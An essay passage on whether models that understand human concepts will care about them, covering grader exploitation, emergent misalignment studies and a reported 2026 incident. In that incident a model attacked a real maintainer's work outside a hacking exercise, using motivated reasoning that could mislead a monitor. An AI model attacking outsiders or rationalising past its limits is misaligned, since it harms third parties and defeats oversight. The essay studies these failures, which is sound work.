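Barnett's argument seems strongest on the order in which a system learns what people mean and acquires its goals. In an older essay, Bensinger imagines programmers who write a goal into a simple program that later becomes extremely intelligent. By the time the program understands what they meant, it already has the goal as they wrote it and no reason to replace it. Language models learn what people mean first, and developers train their conduct afterwards, partly in plain English. This order removes one reason to expect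 that a model won't care what people mean, though it doesn't make the model care.

A year later, Barnett restated his point more simply. Many people had feared an AI that would follow a slightly wrong goal to a literal extreme, and he said language models mostly don't behave like that. He had suggested asking a future model to rate outcomes and using its answers as an adequate "human value function". Critics answered that the old problem would return if a powerful search looked for the outcome with the highest rating, because the function's rare mistakes would then matter far more than its usually accurate ratings.

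### Does a concept have to be right in every case?

Alex Turner, who led the work on attainable utility preservation, argued in a series of essays in 2022 that this danger comes from a particular design, in which one part of the system proposes plans, another grades them, and the system aims for a high grade. The vault's search procedure works this way. Such a system benefits from any plan the grader overrates, so the grader has to be right about every plan the search could find.

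By contrast, an agent that wants the diamond itself to be safe, even if its idea of "safe" is only roughly right, has no reason to choose a plan that would fool its own later judgement. It might think of such a plan, but it would expect the plan to end with the diamond stolen. Turner compares a child who wants to work hard with a child who wants his mother to *judge* that he works hard. Only the second child has a reason to look for ways to fool her.

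Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose one plan in 100,000 is a trick that looks better than every honest plan. A search through a million plans will find about ten tricks and almost certainly choose one. A guard who thinks of twenty plans and picks the best has about a 0.02% chance of finding one.

But a more capable guard would consider more plans. With 100,000 random plans, the chance of finding at least one trick is about 63%, and the guard's own judgement has become a grader that the search can exploit. Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds will also care about not fooling itself, so it can avoid plans it is likely to misjudge. People do this when they distrust an offer that looks too good. This works for mistakes the agent would recognise as mistakes. But if the agent thinks "safe" means "visible on camera", it won't see hacking the camera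 as a mistake.

It's also unclear how to produce an agent with roughly right values, since developers usually train agents with graders. An agent rewarded for good footage may learn to value the footage itself. Turner points to people as evidence that a learner can acquire decent values from imperfect rewards. This is a fair point, though people have limited power and are restrained by others. His argument weakens the claim that every scheme needs perfect concepts, but someone still has to check which values the agent learned.

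### What narrow training can change

If a model already has a concept such as "harm", a little training might change how that concept affects its conduct. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that training can make this change in the wrong direction. After they trained GPT-4o on code with security holes, the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions registered in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational.

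Training on other subjects can produce much higher rates. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts outside their training subject.

One explanation is that the model already has a general concept of a reckless or malicious speaker, and that bad examples serve as evidence that this is the sort of speaker to imitate. Training would then strengthen that concept instead of teaching a separate habit for each subject. Nadaf looked for such a concept in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful training. The test ran identical answers through the model twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the same speaker as cautious. The difference in activations gave four directions for each of four subjects.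 The sets for different subjects overlapped by 51% on average, compared with about 0.08% expected for random sets of four directions in a model of this size.

Nadaf then removed the directions from the model's activations throughout training. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions, each activation **h** becomes

**h′** = **h** − UUᵀ**h**.

Removing the directions reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to a model without any harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The addition result is better evidence that the model already had a general concept of this kind, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. But when Nadaf trained the same model on code, training on insecure examples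 led to no more misaligned answers than training on educational ones (1.8–5.2% compared with 4.5–8.0%), unlike in the original experiment.

Other researchers doubt that one general concept explains the effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that harmful answers were most common on prompts that the original model represented as similar to the training data. Training examples written as advice also caused significantly more misalignment than examples with the same content written as code. In one model, bad medical advice and bad financial advice produced very similar directions, with a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04.

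These findings don't necessarily contradict Nadaf's. Nadaf measured how a model represents reckless speakers before training, while Li and colleagues compared the changes that different training data caused. A model could have a broad concept of recklessness that some data affects strongly and other data hardly at all.

Superficial features of the data matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but the lengths of the responses largely explained this. With responses of similar length, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

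*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* describes models that gave misaligned answers after training on harmless but unusual preferences, such as unpopular tastes in art and music. The rate was 5.88% after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on scatological ones, close to the 4.01% that earlier researchers had found with insecure code. Any odd training may weaken a model's earlier safety training, or the model may group unusual tastes with bad conduct, which most people wouldn't do.

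*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on thirteen sets of training data and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination. Models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour often misbehaved in quite different ways. So training can affect concepts much broader than its examples, but those concepts need not match the human concept of bad behaviour. When a developer trains a model to stop one kind of misbehaviour, the effect on other kinds depends partly on how the model groups them.

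### An agent that knew the answer

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a case where a model's actions didn't match its stated judgement. In July 2026, the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In the worst run, the model tried to compromise the work of a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise. No harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, with the cyber safeguards used for general-release models switched off.

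The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it believed that, it might simply have made a factual mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by returning to a point shortly before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with another AI simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the situation.

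With about four additions, the model's output stated more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, the model still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

In a wider comparison, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models. The clarifications also appeared in a summary, while a real user would normally put such limits in the instructions.

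The models' reasoning helps explain the gap. The models explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11–57% of the runs in which they attacked. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking otherwise. For example, it treated the maintainer's public use of AI coding tools as a sign that the test's designers had set a trap, although many real programmers use such tools. All 15 kinds of bad reason the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer bad reasons, so lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues call it motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they couldn't check this because they had no access to the training process.

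A developer could use the gap by having a separate copy of the model judge each action before it happens. But the same bad reasons can mislead a monitor. In a similar incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

Anthropic's later models did better in a set of 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-5.5 might attack if attacking were easier, because when it stopped, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. The newer Anthropic models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested, which might explain their restraint better than any change in their values. GPT-6 Astra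 stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its rate may be a poor guide to what it would do on a real network.

### Translation or motivation

Supplying the missing facts should usually correct a mistaken belief. Giving Mythos 5 the facts changed its answers but not its actions. An explicit prohibition then stopped it in 22 of 25 runs, so words in the summary could affect what it did. The most likely explanation is that the model understood "this would harm a real person" well enough, but this understanding had little influence on its choices during the task. This supports Soares's view that making a model care is a separate problem from making it understand.

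Understanding and caring are hard to separate in this incident, though. While it worked, Mythos 5 often classified the maintainer as simulated, and so failed to apply the concept "real person" to a real person. Its mistakes consistently favoured the task, which suggests that its aims affected how it used its concepts. If so, a model can define every word as people do and still translate a particular situation wrongly because the wrong answer is useful. Testing its vocabulary in advance wouldn't reveal this.

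Making a model care also requires some translation. Developers have to reward the right conduct or find the right part of the network, and either way they need to tell whether they have strengthened "avoid harming people" or "say that harming people is wrong". A model would answer direct questions the same way in both cases. This is the same difficulty as telling the human simulator from the direct translator, and it arises here even though the model has the human concept. Betley's experiment shows how easily the connection between concept and conduct can go wrong, since a model that knows what harm is can also use that knowledge to cause it.

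### From familiar cases to unfamiliar ones

Suppose a model agrees with people about 1,000 outcomes chosen at random from ordinary life. If it disagreed with them about a fraction *p* of such outcomes, the chance of a perfect score would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is below 5% when *p* is above 0.3%, so *p* is probably no higher than that. But a search for highly rated plans may favour unusual outcomes, just as debaters may ask unusual questions. If the search makes some outcomes 100 times as likely as they are in ordinary life, the limit on disagreement rises to 30% of the outcomes it finds. Agreement on familiar cases is therefore good evidence that a chatbot will agree with people when it answers ordinary questions, but much weaker evidence that an optimiser will agree with them about the outcomes it selects.

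Training may also have less influence in less familiar cases. Li and colleagues found that a misaligned model's answers tended to be less harmful the further the prompts were from its training data, with an average correlation of −0.73. If the effect of training for *good* conduct fades in the same way, a model trained mostly on short conversations might behave worst during long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest something similar about Mythos 5, but they tested models only on cybersecurity exercises.

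Concepts learned from text may do better, because people write about imaginary machines, distant planets and moral dilemmas that nobody has faced. This gives a language model far more to go on than a list of everyday examples. Such a model could probably give a sensible answer about a swarm of nanobots in a vault. Barnett asks only for judgement about as good as an ordinary person's, which is a reasonable standard for outcomes that ordinary people can judge. But when a plan depends on physics that nobody understands, people can't judge it until someone explains what it would do, so until then the model has no human judgement to match.
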